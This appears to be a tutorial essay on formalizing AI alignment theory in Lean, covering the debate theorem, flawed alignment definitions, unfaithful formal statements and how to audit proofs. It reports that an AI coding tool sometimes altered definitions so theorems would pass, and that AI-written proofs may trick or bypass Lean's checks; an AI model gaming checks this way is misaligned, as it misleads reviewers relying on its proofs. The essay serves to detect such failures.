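Irving's theorem is about debate, which he proposed with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judges. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) examines whether an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation while the human answers only a few questions.

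A program M represents the task. It runs for T steps and can ask an "oracle", which represents human judgement, yes-or-no questions. The oracle's answers are random, since people disagree. The main assumption is that M isn't too sensitive to them. If the oracle's probabilities of answering yes change by at most ε, then the probability that M outputs yes must change by less than Kε, for some fixed number K.

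Under this assumption, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a protocol in which an honest debater defending the correct answer wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the opponent does. The honest debater needs time on the order of K²T log T, and the judge asks the oracle on the order of K² questions. So if K stays fixed, longer tasks don't need more human judgements.

At each step of the protocol, one debater, Alice, states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1, and a random draw with that probability then sets the bit. Her opponent, Bob, can accept her stated probability or challenge it. If he challenges it, the judge asks the oracle the same question many times and compares the answers with that probability. The number of questions is fixed but can be large. For K = 1, the paper's formula gives about 20 million.

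To count questions, Irving needed a definition of a program that can learn about the oracle only by asking it something.

```lean
inductive Comp {I : Type} (s : Set I) (α : Type) : Type 1 where
  | pure' : α → Comp s α
  | sample' : {β : Type} → Prob β → (β → Comp s α) → Comp s α
  | query' : (o : I) → o ∈ s → (n : ℕ) → Vector Bool n →
      Comp s α → Comp s α → Comp s α
```

A computation can therefore stop with a result, draw a random value and continue, or query an oracle. A query specifies an oracle `o` from the permitted set `s` and a question written as a string of n bits, and the answer determines which of two further computations runs next. Irving gave the participants separate oracles so that he could count each participant's queries, although all the oracles represent the same human judgement.

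The Lean theorem differs slightly from the one in the paper. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page in the Lean package index Reservoir, the theorem proves correctness, leaves out memory use and counts only oracle queries as time. It also requires the condition on K only for the input under debate, which makes it slightly stronger.

In the paper, Alice and Bob each contribute a random number so that neither can rig the result alone, while the Lean protocol takes its randomness from outside. Irving's proof therefore doesn't cover the joint draw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also changed the constants, and advise readers to trust the formalized ones if unsure.

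The condition on K is easy to get wrong when translating it into Lean. The paper compares the oracle with "any other oracle" using a strict inequality. If the Lean definition omits "other", it also compares the oracle with itself and requires 0 < 0, so no program can satisfy it.

Irving describes modest benefits. He called the theorem fairly simple and the work "a fun exercise" that helped him learn how Lean 4 differs from Lean 3. According to the paper, the main purpose was to learn Lean 4. He also produced definitions he could reuse for later results, and Eric Wieser carefully reviewed the code and made suggestions that improved it. Irving doesn't mention finding an error in the original argument or say how long the work took.

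### Self-replacing systems in HOL

Before Lean became popular, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) formalized mathematics for alignment in an older proof assistant, HOL4. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* studies a system that can replace itself with a new version. The system should accept a replacement only if it has a proof that the new version is safe, so its designers need to know that whatever the system can prove is true. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system's logic, if consistent, can't prove this about itself.

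Fallenstein and Kumar get around this by adding the assumption that a certain very large infinite set exists. They use this assumption to build a model of a copy of the logic inside the logic. Anything provable in the inner copy is true in the model. For a given statement, their software then proves that it is true in the model if and only if it is true outside the model.

This works only once, because proofs in the inner copy can't use the extra assumption. To allow repeated replacements, Fallenstein and Kumar use a series of nested large sets. A proof that assumes t of these sets in the inner copy gives a result that assumes t + 1 outside. Each replacement therefore lowers the number of assumed sets by one, along with the number of future updates left to account for.

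The software took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script, on top of Kumar's earlier formalization of the logic. Fallenstein and Kumar left applying it to an actual self-modifying system to future work. The project is far too big for a beginner, but one part is worth copying on a smaller scale. The earlier formalization had assumed its own list of set theory axioms, and Fallenstein and Kumar proved that these follow from a standard assumption that set theorists had already studied. The proof gave them more confidence that the list was right.

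### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Alignment theorists often model an agent as maximizing expected utility, and the usual justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. If an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) formalizes the theorem in Lean 4 and claims several applications to alignment.

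The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent's best outcome is a holiday in Paris, its worst is a holiday in a remote village, and Rome is in between. Paris gets utility 1 and the village gets 0. If the agent is indifferent between Rome and a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, Rome gets 0.7.

The axioms include completeness (the agent can compare any two lotteries) and transitivity. Independence means that if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still does after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Continuity is supposed to mean that some gamble between Paris and the village is better than Rome, and another is worse.

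Li's version of continuity is wrong, in both the mathematical notation and the Lean code printed in the paper. The axiom should apply only when Paris is strictly better than Rome and Rome is strictly better than the village. Li requires Paris to be strictly better than the village, but lets Rome be exactly as good as either of them. So we can put Paris in Rome's place. The axiom then requires some gamble between Paris and the village to be strictly better than getting Paris for certain. But independence implies that every such gamble is worse than Paris.

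The axioms therefore contradict each other if the agent strictly prefers any lottery to another. Only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries satisfy them, and a constant utility function represents those agents. Lean's kernel could still accept a valid proof of this theorem. Li reports checking that preferences based on expected utility satisfy all the axioms, but the code printed for this check covers only independence. Trying to prove continuity would have exposed the mistake.

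The alignment claims have further problems. Li defines an AI system with aligned preferences as one that satisfies the axioms above and some extra conditions, including these two:

```lean
deferencePrinciple : ∀ p q : Lottery X,
  (∀ r : Lottery X, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q
safetyConstraint : ∀ p : Lottery X, ∀ x : X,
  isCatastrophic x → p.val x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
```

The safety constraint requires that for every lottery p with any risk of catastrophe, there is a lottery q that the AI ranks at least as high. Every lottery ranks at least as high as itself, so q can be p and the constraint excludes nothing. Yet Li describes it as establishing "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes".

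The formal statement of the deference principle is backwards. Its premise is that humans prefer q to everything they prefer p to, so they consider q at least as good as p. But its conclusion is that the AI must like p at least as much as q. Li's explanation in words has p and q in the correct order.

Since the definition also includes the faulty continuity axiom, an AI meets the definition only if it is indifferent between all lotteries, including one that makes a catastrophe certain. Such an AI meets all the other conditions too.

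Li also claims to prove that reward models learned from human comparisons have complete and transitive preferences. But the printed code declares this with the keyword `axiom`, which makes Lean accept a statement without proof. The statement is false as written, because the code lets a user give a reward model any preference relation. For example, the relation could rank lottery a above lottery b and make no other comparisons. It would fit a dataset containing only that comparison, but it wouldn't be complete. Anyone who uses this axiom can therefore derive a contradiction, and from that prove any statement.

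Another function is supposed to work out a utility function from an agent's preferences. The paper's version is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, although a comment lists outputs such as 0.85 for Apple shares. Li's definition of safe exploration requires a proof that a policy is safe before the policy can count as an example. The only lemma printed there repeats one of the definition's conditions.

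So none of these alignment claims follow from what the printed code proves. The theorem is easier to fix, since requiring strict preferences in the continuity axiom gives the standard result.

Repairing the safety constraint would be a better exercise for an apprentice. The apprentice would need to find a stronger condition than the obvious one, which is that q must be strictly better than p. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the obvious condition means only that no catastrophe is among its favourite outcomes. An AI could satisfy it and still accept a 99% risk of catastrophe for a small chance of something it liked slightly more.

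## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

Lean checks a proof against the statement in the file, and no existing program can reliably check whether that statement says what its author meant.

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for AI-written Lean code that compiles but doesn't express the intended mathematics. People also write code with this flaw, such as Li's safety constraint, which every AI system satisfies.

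### Common mistakes

A vacuous statement has assumptions that nothing satisfies, as in this theorem:

```lean
theorem surprising (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n = 37 := by
  omega
```

No natural number is less than 0, so Lean accepts the theorem and would accept it with any other conclusion. Vacuous statements in real projects are harder to spot because the contradiction usually comes from several assumptions together. It can also come from one missing word. For example, if the Lean version of the debate theorem's condition on K omits "other" from "any other oracle", no program satisfies the condition.

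Another common mistake is to put "for all" and "there exists" in the wrong order. Suppose a learner wants to say that an agent with infinitely many actions, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, has a best one.

```lean
def HasBestAction (U : ℕ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ a, ∃ b, U a ≤ U b
```

The definition `∀ a, ∃ b, U a ≤ U b` requires only that for every action a there is some action b at least as good. Since b can be a itself, every utility function meets the definition, including U(a) = a, for which each action is worse than the next. The learner should have written `∃ b, ∀ a, U a ≤ U b`, which requires one action b to be at least as good as all the others. The two versions sound alike in English, so the mistake is easy to miss when reading quickly.

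A definition can also be weaker than its name suggests. The next one is supposed to describe a function that sorts lists of numbers.

```lean
def SortsLists (f : List ℕ → List ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

Suppose a Lean definition named `SortsLists` requires a function's output to be in increasing order, but not to contain the same numbers as the input. A function that always returns the empty list would then satisfy the definition. A reader who sees the name `SortsLists` in a later theorem will probably assume that the definition includes the missing condition.

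Lean's conventions cause trouble even when the formula looks exactly like the one on paper. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib needs a value for 1/0 and uses 0. For natural numbers, subtraction stops at 0 and division discards the remainder.

```lean
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (3 : ℕ) / 2 = 1 := by norm_num
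```

Yanahama and Sannai use 3/2 as their example of a hallucination. If an AI system formalizes "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying that the numbers are real, Lean treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers, and the system can end up proving that 3/2 = 1.

Division by zero could cause more serious errors in alignment theory. Suppose a definition of safe shutdown says that the probability of a catastrophe, given that someone presses the off switch, is at most 1%. The learner writes this as the probability of both events divided by the probability of a press. If an agent makes sure nobody can press the switch, the ratio is 0/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the agent meets the definition. On paper, the conditional probability would be undefined, and a reader might ask about this case. The definition needs a separate condition that the probability of a press is greater than 0.

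Extra assumptions are more likely to go unnoticed than missing ones. When the quantilizer theorem lacked the assumption that costs are never negative, the proof got stuck and the learner had to find out why. An unnecessary assumption makes the proof easier, so the learner has no reason to look at it. Yanahama and Sannai also list goal substitution, where the formal theorem answers a different question from the original. They cite a 2022 study in which Wu and colleagues examined 150 failed AI translations and found that wrong definitions were the most common problem. AI systems have improved a lot since then, but learners in alignment theory should still expect definitions to cause the most trouble, because Mathlib won't contain the ones they need.

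### A quantilizer that can't exist

The correct definition of a quantilizer requires that no action's probability Q(a) exceed γ(a)/q, which limits the quantilizer's expected cost to at most 1/q times that of γ. The apprentice could easily write Q(a) ≤ q·γ(a) instead, because q is a fraction and taking a fraction of something usually means multiplying by it.

With ten equally likely actions and q = 0.2, the wrong definition gives each action a probability of at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the probabilities add up to at most 0.2. But they also have to add up to 1. In general, adding the inequality over all the actions gives

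1 = Σ Q(a) ≤ q Σ γ(a) = q,

which is impossible when q is below 1. No Q meets the definition, and Lean can prove this.

```lean
import Mathlib

variable {A : Type} [Fintype A]

structure IsFaultyQuantilizer (γ U : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ) (Q : A → ℝ) : Prop where
  nonneg : ∀ a, 0 ≤ Q a
  total : ∑ a, Q a = 1
  cap : ∀ a, Q a ≤ q * γ a
  best_first : ∀ a b, U a < U b → 0 < Q a → Q b = q * γ b

theorem no_quantilizer (γ U Q : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
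    (hγ : ∑ a, γ a = 1) (hq : q < 1)
    (hQ : IsFaultyQuantilizer γ U q Q) : False := by
  have h : ∑ a, Q a ≤ ∑ a, q * γ a :=
    Finset.sum_le_sum (fun a _ => hQ.cap a)
  rw [hQ.total, ← Finset.mul_sum, hγ] at h   -- h : 1 ≤ q * 1
  linarith

theorem never_any_cost (γ U c Q : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
    (hγ : ∑ a, γ a = 1) (hq : q < 1)
    (hQ : IsFaultyQuantilizer γ U q Q) :
    ∑ a, Q a * c a = 0 :=
  (no_quantilizer γ U Q q hγ hq hQ).elim
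```

In `no_quantilizer`, the `have` line adds up the `cap` inequalities, and the `rw` line replaces the sums of Q and γ with 1. The tactic `linarith`, which handles linear inequalities, finds the contradiction between 1 ≤ q and q < 1. The theorem `never_any_cost` uses `.elim`, which derives any conclusion from a contradiction, to prove that the agent's expected cost is exactly 0. The proof works for any cost function c, even one that gives every action a cost of 10. Lean also accepts the proof if the learner changes the 0 in the conclusion to a million.

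Someone who had written `no_quantilizer` themselves would know that something was wrong. But if an AI system or an automatic tactic found the same contradiction in the middle of a long proof, the learner might see only that Lean had accepted `never_any_cost`.

The apprentice could also use the faulty definition without anyone finding the contradiction. The proof from the correct version still works with q in place of 1/q, and gives

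Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ q Σ γ(a)c(a).

For q = 0.1, this seems to limit the quantilizer's harm to a tenth of γ's, whereas Taylor's bound allows ten times γ's harm. The apprentice should be suspicious of a bound a hundred times tighter than the published one.

The quickest way to find the mistake is to try to build one quantilizer. If two actions are equally likely and have utilities 1 and 0, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 should always take the better action. With the correct definition, Lean confirms that this works.

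```lean
theorem takes_the_better :
    IsQuantilizer (A := Fin 2) ![1/2, 1/2] ![1, 0] (1/2) ![1, 0] where
  nonneg := by intro a; fin_cases a <;> norm_num
  total := by simp [Fin.sum_univ_two]
  cap := by intro a; fin_cases a <;> norm_num
  best_first := by intro a b; fin_cases a <;> fin_cases b <;> norm_num
```

`Fin 2` is a set with two elements, which here stand for the two actions. Each pair in square brackets gives one value per action. The four values after `Fin 2` are γ, U, q and Q. The tactic `fin_cases` checks the actions one at a time, and `norm_num` does the arithmetic.

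If the learner replaces `IsQuantilizer` with `IsFaultyQuantilizer`, the `cap` line fails because it requires 1 ≤ 1/4. The learner then only has to ask why an agent that should qualify doesn't.

The example has to be realistic. The correct theorem in the previous section didn't assume that γ adds up to 1, because its proof didn't need to. Without that assumption, some functions meet the faulty definition. If there are ten actions, each with γ = 0.5, and q = 0.2, then Q(a) = 0.1 satisfies every condition. But those values of γ add up to 5, so they aren't probabilities. A learner who accepted this example would conclude that the definition was fine, although it excludes every agent the theorem is meant to describe.

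### Misstatements in benchmarks and published results

Formal benchmarks, the collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers, contain many unfaithful statements. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for two benchmarks. ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics, had mistakes in 118 of its 371 problems (31.8%). PutnamBench, which uses problems from the Putnam competition for university students, had mistakes in at least 58 of its 672 Lean statements (8.6%).

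People wrote the faulty ProofNet statements, so keeping AI systems from writing the statement does not ensure that it is correct. The ProofNet problems were also well understood and had standard definitions, so I would be surprised if first attempts in alignment theory had a lower error rate.

An error in the formal statement can make a hard problem easy. Yanahama and Sannai cite Boris Alexeev's account of formalizing Paul Erdős's open problems. Alexeev found many faulty versions, which mixed up variables or boundaries, left out assumptions that mathematicians take for granted, or turned out to state different problems. For example, if a question is about large numbers but the formal version starts at 0, a prover might "solve" it with a counterexample at 0.

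The formal theorem can also be easier to prove than the public claim about it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. OpenAI described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a prize of $1 million each. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the released Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. He quotes the official problem description, which excludes that form unless the solver also establishes further properties. Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement, but anyone can check the passage he quotes. If he has read the Lean theorem correctly, its proof may be valid without settling the part of the problem that OpenAI mentioned.

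OpenAI's largest release that month, 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model published on 6 October, shows how little it can mean for a paper to come with Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's own estimate that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena Project blog, puts the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45%.

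In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the Xena post counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which the post calls impressive, rather than the conjecture. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, and the post suggests that the company published before some formalizations were finished.

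Perhaps no one had checked the statements that were there, either. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, report that the release's catalog of formalizations listed its own review status as unchecked when they consulted it on 9 October. They point out that the catalog includes a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, and that people have to read the definitions to know whether the file's function and region are the ones number theorists mean.

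An earlier OpenAI release, published on 1 August with ten results in 249 pages, was easier to check. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an article on a technology company's blog, OpenAI listed twelve formal theorems by name and gave the file containing each. A specialist could therefore start with those twelve statements instead of the whole document. The review status was "agent-reviewed", so AI agents had looked at the statements, but that isn't the same as a mathematician in the field confirming them.

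Lean still seems to have been useful in October. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* cites a Retraction Watch report that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. According to the Xena post, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. Lean is good at catching sign errors in proofs, but it can't catch one in a definition if the proof still works.

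Even when the formal statement is faithful, the Lean proof may differ from the one in the paper. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two solutions. Anyone who wants to learn why the theorem is true would need to know which proof they are reading.

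### Checking a statement step by step

The best time to check a statement is before anyone tries to prove it. A wrong definition takes a few minutes to fix at that point, but could take weeks once fifty lemmas depend on it.

The apprentice should begin by writing the definitions and the main statement themselves, first in ordinary mathematical language and then in Lean. An AI system can answer questions about syntax, but the apprentice should be able to say why each condition is there. This produces a target file in which every proof is a `sorry`. A mentor can read the file without following any proofs and later compare it with the finished work. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization, reviewers likewise examine each new problem before accepting it, and a tool called Comparator then checks submitted solutions.

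The next check is to prove sanity lemmas, which are small theorems that should obviously follow if the definition is right. For example, when q = 1, a quantilizer's top fraction includes every action, so the agent should choose exactly as γ does.

```lean
theorem copies_base (γ U Q : A → ℝ) (hγ : ∑ a, γ a = 1)
    (hQ : IsQuantilizer γ U 1 Q) : ∀ a, Q a = γ a := by
  sorry
```

This is a reasonable test, but the faulty definition passes it too, because multiplying by 1 and dividing by 1 give the same result. The faulty definition also satisfies the lemma that the quantilizer never takes an action that has probability 0 under γ. A sanity lemma helps only if the mistake would make it false or impossible to prove, and the apprentice doesn't know in advance what the mistake is, so it is worth testing ordinary values as well as extreme ones. A vacuous definition passes every sanity lemma of the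 form "if Q is a quantilizer, then…", because no Q satisfies the definition.

That is why the apprentice also needs an instance, something that should meet the definition and does. The theorem `takes_the_better` is one. An instance that satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions at once is better still, because assumptions that are each satisfiable alone can contradict each other. It is also worth trying to have an automatic prover derive `False` from the assumptions. A derivation would show that the statement is vacuous, but the prover may fail to find one even when the assumptions are contradictory.

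An instance shows that a definition can be satisfied. To check whether the definition is too loose, the apprentice needs a non-instance, something the definition should exclude. For example, a quantilizer with q = 1 copies γ, so an agent that always takes the better of two actions equally likely under γ isn't a quantilizer for that q.

```lean
example : ¬ IsQuantilizer (A := Fin 2) ![1/2, 1/2] ![1, 0] 1 ![1, 0] := by
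  intro h
  have h0 := h.cap 0     -- says that 1 ≤ 1 / 2 / 1
  norm_num at h0
```

The faulty definition also passes this test, because it agrees with the correct one when q = 1. When q is below 1, it excludes every agent, so it passes every test of this kind. But `SortsLists` would fail when the learner tried to prove that the function returning the empty list doesn't sort. Li's safety constraint would also fail when the learner tried to prove that it excludes an AI that accepts a certain catastrophe. Good non-instances are often the systems that worried the definition's author.

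The next step is to ask someone else to formalize the same prose without seeing the existing Lean version. If both people understood the definition the same way, the apprentice should be able to prove in Lean that the two versions agree. For quantilizers, this means proving that for every γ, U, q and Q in the allowed range, Q meets one definition exactly when it meets the other. A version based on Carey's formula, for example, would treat tied actions differently from `IsQuantilizer`. The apprentice would then have to decide which version they meant, though neither is necessarily wrong.

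The check should compare the definitions as well as the finished theorems. Once Lean has proofs of two theorems, it can trivially prove that each implies the other, even if they are about different things. Min and colleagues give the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, which are equivalent in this sense because both are true.

Researchers have tried to get around this by restricting what an automatic comparison can use. A checker called BEq+ allows only a few simple tactics and no general search for a proof. Min and colleagues report that 98.0% of the pairs it accepts do match, but that it accepts only 48.3% of the pairs that match. A stricter method, which only unfolds definitions and computes, made no false matches but found only 30.9% of the true ones. BEq+ can still wrongly match easy statements, such as n · 1 = n and n + 0 = n, because it can prove each of them separately.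 Because both methods miss more than half of the true matches, a failed comparison is weak evidence of a mistake, and a person has to look at the pair.

A second formalization is also less useful if it isn't independent. Two people who learned the definition from the same ambiguous paper may misread it in the same way, and so may two copies of the same AI model.

Finally, someone who hasn't seen the original prose should translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language. For the faulty quantilizer, they should write something like "no action has more than q times its probability under γ", which the apprentice can compare with the original. The translator needs to work from the conditions, not the names. Anyone who knows what a quantilizer is might see `IsQuantilizer` and write the textbook definition from memory. Renaming it `P` before handing over the file would help prevent this.

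Language models can do this translation. Min and colleagues say that most evaluations of autoformalization rely on a language model to judge whether the statements match, often after translating the formal one back into ordinary language. They stress that this doesn't guarantee a match. LeanSide's users caught most but not all of its unfaithful translations by comparing the two versions in ordinary language.

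There is little evidence about how many errors the whole procedure would catch, or which step matters most. For a short definition, building an instance and a non-instance is probably the best use of an hour, since Lean checks the results and the apprentice can work alone.

### Finding the definitions that matter

A large project may contain thousands of definitions and lemmas, but few of them affect what its main theorem means. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool called Lean Compass to find those few. It is part of Lean Atlas, which displays a Lean project as a graph showing which parts depend on which others.

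Lean Compass relies on the difference between a statement and its proof. A reader can skip a lemma that appears only in the proof of a theorem, because the kernel has already checked that the theorem follows and the theorem's meaning doesn't depend on the lemma. But the reader has to understand every definition that appears in the statement, and any definitions those use in turn.

The tool starts with the theorem the user chooses and follows every project-specific name in its statement. It also follows the names in the body of each definition it reaches, but for theorems it follows only the names in the statement, not the proof. When it finds no new names, it adds every axiom in the project, because axioms are assumed without proof.

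Yanahama and Sannai tried Lean Compass on six projects. For each main theorem they chose, they counted all the items it depends on, then the items left after Lean Compass removed those used only in proofs.

| Project | Average reduction | Example theorem | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 99% | `MediumPNT` | 309 | 1 |
| Carleson's theorem | 96.2% | `classical_carleson` | 1,963 | 5 |
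| Brownian motion | 94.4% | `IsBrownian_brownian` | 227 | 14 |
| PhysLib (theoretical physics) | 69.0% | `wicks_theorem` | 196 | 94 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 59.8% | `Mazur_Frey` | 23 | 16 |
| XMSS (digital signatures) | 27.3% | `random_oracle_composition` | 9 | 8 |

The count includes the theorem itself, so a result of 1 means the statement uses only Lean's standard library and Mathlib. For the classical version of Carleson's theorem, a mathematician would have five items to read instead of almost two thousand. The cubes that caused trouble in that project are part of the proof, so someone checking only what the final theorem says shouldn't need to read about them.

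The tool helps much less when the statement depends on many definitions, as in XMSS. Alignment theory will probably resemble XMSS more than the prime number theorem, because researchers have to define agents, environments and preferences before they can state a theorem. For the quantilizer bound, the reader needs to read the theorem and the definition of `IsQuantilizer`, which together make up almost the entire file.

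Lean Compass also can't verify that the remaining definitions are right. If someone ran it on `never_any_cost`, it would keep `IsFaultyQuantilizer` and drop `no_quantilizer`, because that theorem appears only in the proof. This follows the rule, but `no_quantilizer` is the only line in the file that explicitly states the problem. To find the problem, a reader who trusted the shorter list would have to spot the wrong formula in `cap` or try to build an instance.

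Yanahama and Sannai argue that if every item on the list is right, and so are Lean's standard library and Mathlib, then the chosen theorem means what it should. But a Mathlib definition can be right for Mathlib's purposes and still surprise the reader. For example, the shutdown definition that allows 0/0 uses ordinary Mathlib division, which wouldn't appear on the list. The evaluation counted items, and Yanahama and Sannai acknowledge that it didn't measure how much time people saved or how many mistakes they found.

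### A proposal to formalize AI safety mathematics

A 2026 proposal on Manifund, a website where people raise money for projects, would apply several of these checks to alignment theory. Its author is a trained mathematician who has some experience with Lean 4 and has completed MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They want to build a public collection of definitions, theorems and conjectures from the field. It could include work by John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, who both study the theory of agents, and older MIRI research such as quantilizers.

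The author would write the statements without AI assistance and leave most of the proofs to AI systems. Each entry would begin with a short article in ordinary mathematical language, containing only the definitions, the main statement, and notes on any differences from the source. A hand-written target file would state the same content in Lean and include sanity lemmas. Proofs found by AI systems would go in separate solution files, with Comparator settings so that readers could check that the solutions prove the statements in the target file.

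This separation addresses a problem the author has already met. They report that Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove, but they don't specify which definitions or how often. A system whose task is to get Lean to accept a file has an incentive to do this, because it can succeed by changing what the theorem states. LeanSide's silent corrections of students' mistakes had a similar cause.

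If the definitions are in a separate file that the AI system can't change, it can't pass off an easier theorem as the original. But it can still exploit a mistake that was in the definitions from the start. If the target file contained the faulty quantilizer, for example, the solution would match the file and prove that the agent never causes any cost.

In some entries, the author would even replace a definition with `sorry`, if other theorems in the file specify enough of its properties. An AI system could then choose how to construct the object, as long as it has the right properties. This seems risky for a beginner, because the AI system is free to ignore any property they forget to list.

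The author says the approach is useful when statements are short compared with their proofs, because people then need to read only a small part of the code. The quantilizer bound doesn't meet this condition, since its proof takes a few lines. Logical induction, MIRI's theory of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, is more likely to meet it, although its definitions are long too.

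The proposal asks for $7,000 to $30,000, which would pay for two to six months of work. Its author admits that theoretical AI safety currently needs good definitions and conjectures more than proofs. They think the project would be worthwhile mainly for the skills and tools it produced, which could become more valuable as AI systems get better at proving whatever people can state.

One of the author's more speculative ideas is to test how well people can spot deliberately misleading formalizations, with and without AI assistance. A mentor could try a small version by giving an apprentice ten definitions, some secretly weakened, and asking which ones still match their names.

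## Auditing a finished proof

After a mentor has read the statement in a finished Lean file and agreed with it, they still need to know whether the file proves it. They can usually find out by running a few checks, without reading the proof. The number of checks they need depends mainly on who wrote the file.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest files, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which contain code meant to trick the reader or bypass Lean's checks. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. An AI system that keeps trying until Lean accepts something could end up using such a trick simply because it works.

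### The checks in order

Each check in the table catches something that the ones above it can miss.

| Check | What it rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compile a clean copy | failed steps, missing files | a lemma without a proof |
| Search for `sorry` | openly marked gaps | gaps under another name, extra axioms |
| List the axioms | missing proofs, extra axioms, reliance on compiled code | changed definitions, code that tampers with Lean |
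| Run Comparator | changed statements and definitions, most tampering | a bug in Lean's kernel |
| Run nanoda | bugs that affect only Lean's own kernel | bugs that fool both kernels |

None of these checks can detect a target file that states the wrong theorem.

The mentor should download a fresh copy of the project and run `lake build`, the command that compiles it, because a proof may work on the apprentice's computer only thanks to a file they forgot to submit. Some people publish proofs that don't run at all. Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, asked on the Lean community's chat forum about a claimed proof of a famous open problem, which supposedly contained no `sorry`. Michael Rothgang replied that 140 lines seemed impossibly short, and that when he tried the code in the Lean playground, the server didn't start.

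If the project compiles, a text search for `sorry` shows where its author knowingly left gaps. The search can miss gaps marked with `admit`, which Lean accepts as another name for `sorry`, and gaps in a different file from the main theorem.

```lean
theorem helper (n : Nat) : n < 5 := by
  sorry

theorem main_result : 7 < 5 := helper 7

#print axioms main_result
-- 'main_result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
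```

The only gap is in `helper`, a lemma that `main_result` uses, so Lean puts its warning on `helper`. The editor still displays a blue double check mark beside `main_result`, which normally means that the kernel has accepted the proof.

The `#print axioms` command finds the gap because it lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use. Lean represents a missing proof as an axiom called `sorryAx`. Three other axioms are standard in Lean's logic, and the mentor can ignore them. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type. The apprentice should explain anything else on the list.

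This check would also list Li's axiom about reward models for any theorem that relied on it. A search for `sorry` would miss the axiom.

Teachers can also forbid axioms to control what students may assume. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a tool for marking homework, gives an exercise in which students assume that "not not p" implies p for every statement p, and must prove that every statement is either true or false. Lean's library already proves the conclusion using the axiom `Classical.choice`, so a student could just cite that proof. If the teacher forbids the axiom for this exercise, the autograder gives no marks for a proof that depends on it.

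### Running Comparator

The list of axioms doesn't show whether the apprentice, or an AI system working for them, has changed a definition. Comparator checks this by comparing the solution with the mentor's target file. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, it works in four steps:

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the results as plain data.
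2. It checks that the chosen theorems have the same statements in both files, and that every definition those statements use is the same too.
3. It checks that the proofs use only the axioms the mentor permits.
4. It runs the solution through Lean's kernel again.

For the quantilizer bound, the mentor could use these settings:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Target",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
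  "theorem_names": ["quantilizer_bound"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Suppose an AI system changed the `cap` condition in its copy of `IsQuantilizer`. The theorem `quantilizer_bound` would still read the same, and its axioms could look normal, but Comparator would reject the solution because the definition no longer matched the original.

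The mentor has to be more careful with an untrusted file, because compiling a Lean file runs any code inside it. That code could alter the target file, so Reservoir warns against compiling an untrusted solution before running Comparator. For an AI-written file, the mentor can either skip the first three checks, which Comparator covers, or do them on a separate machine.

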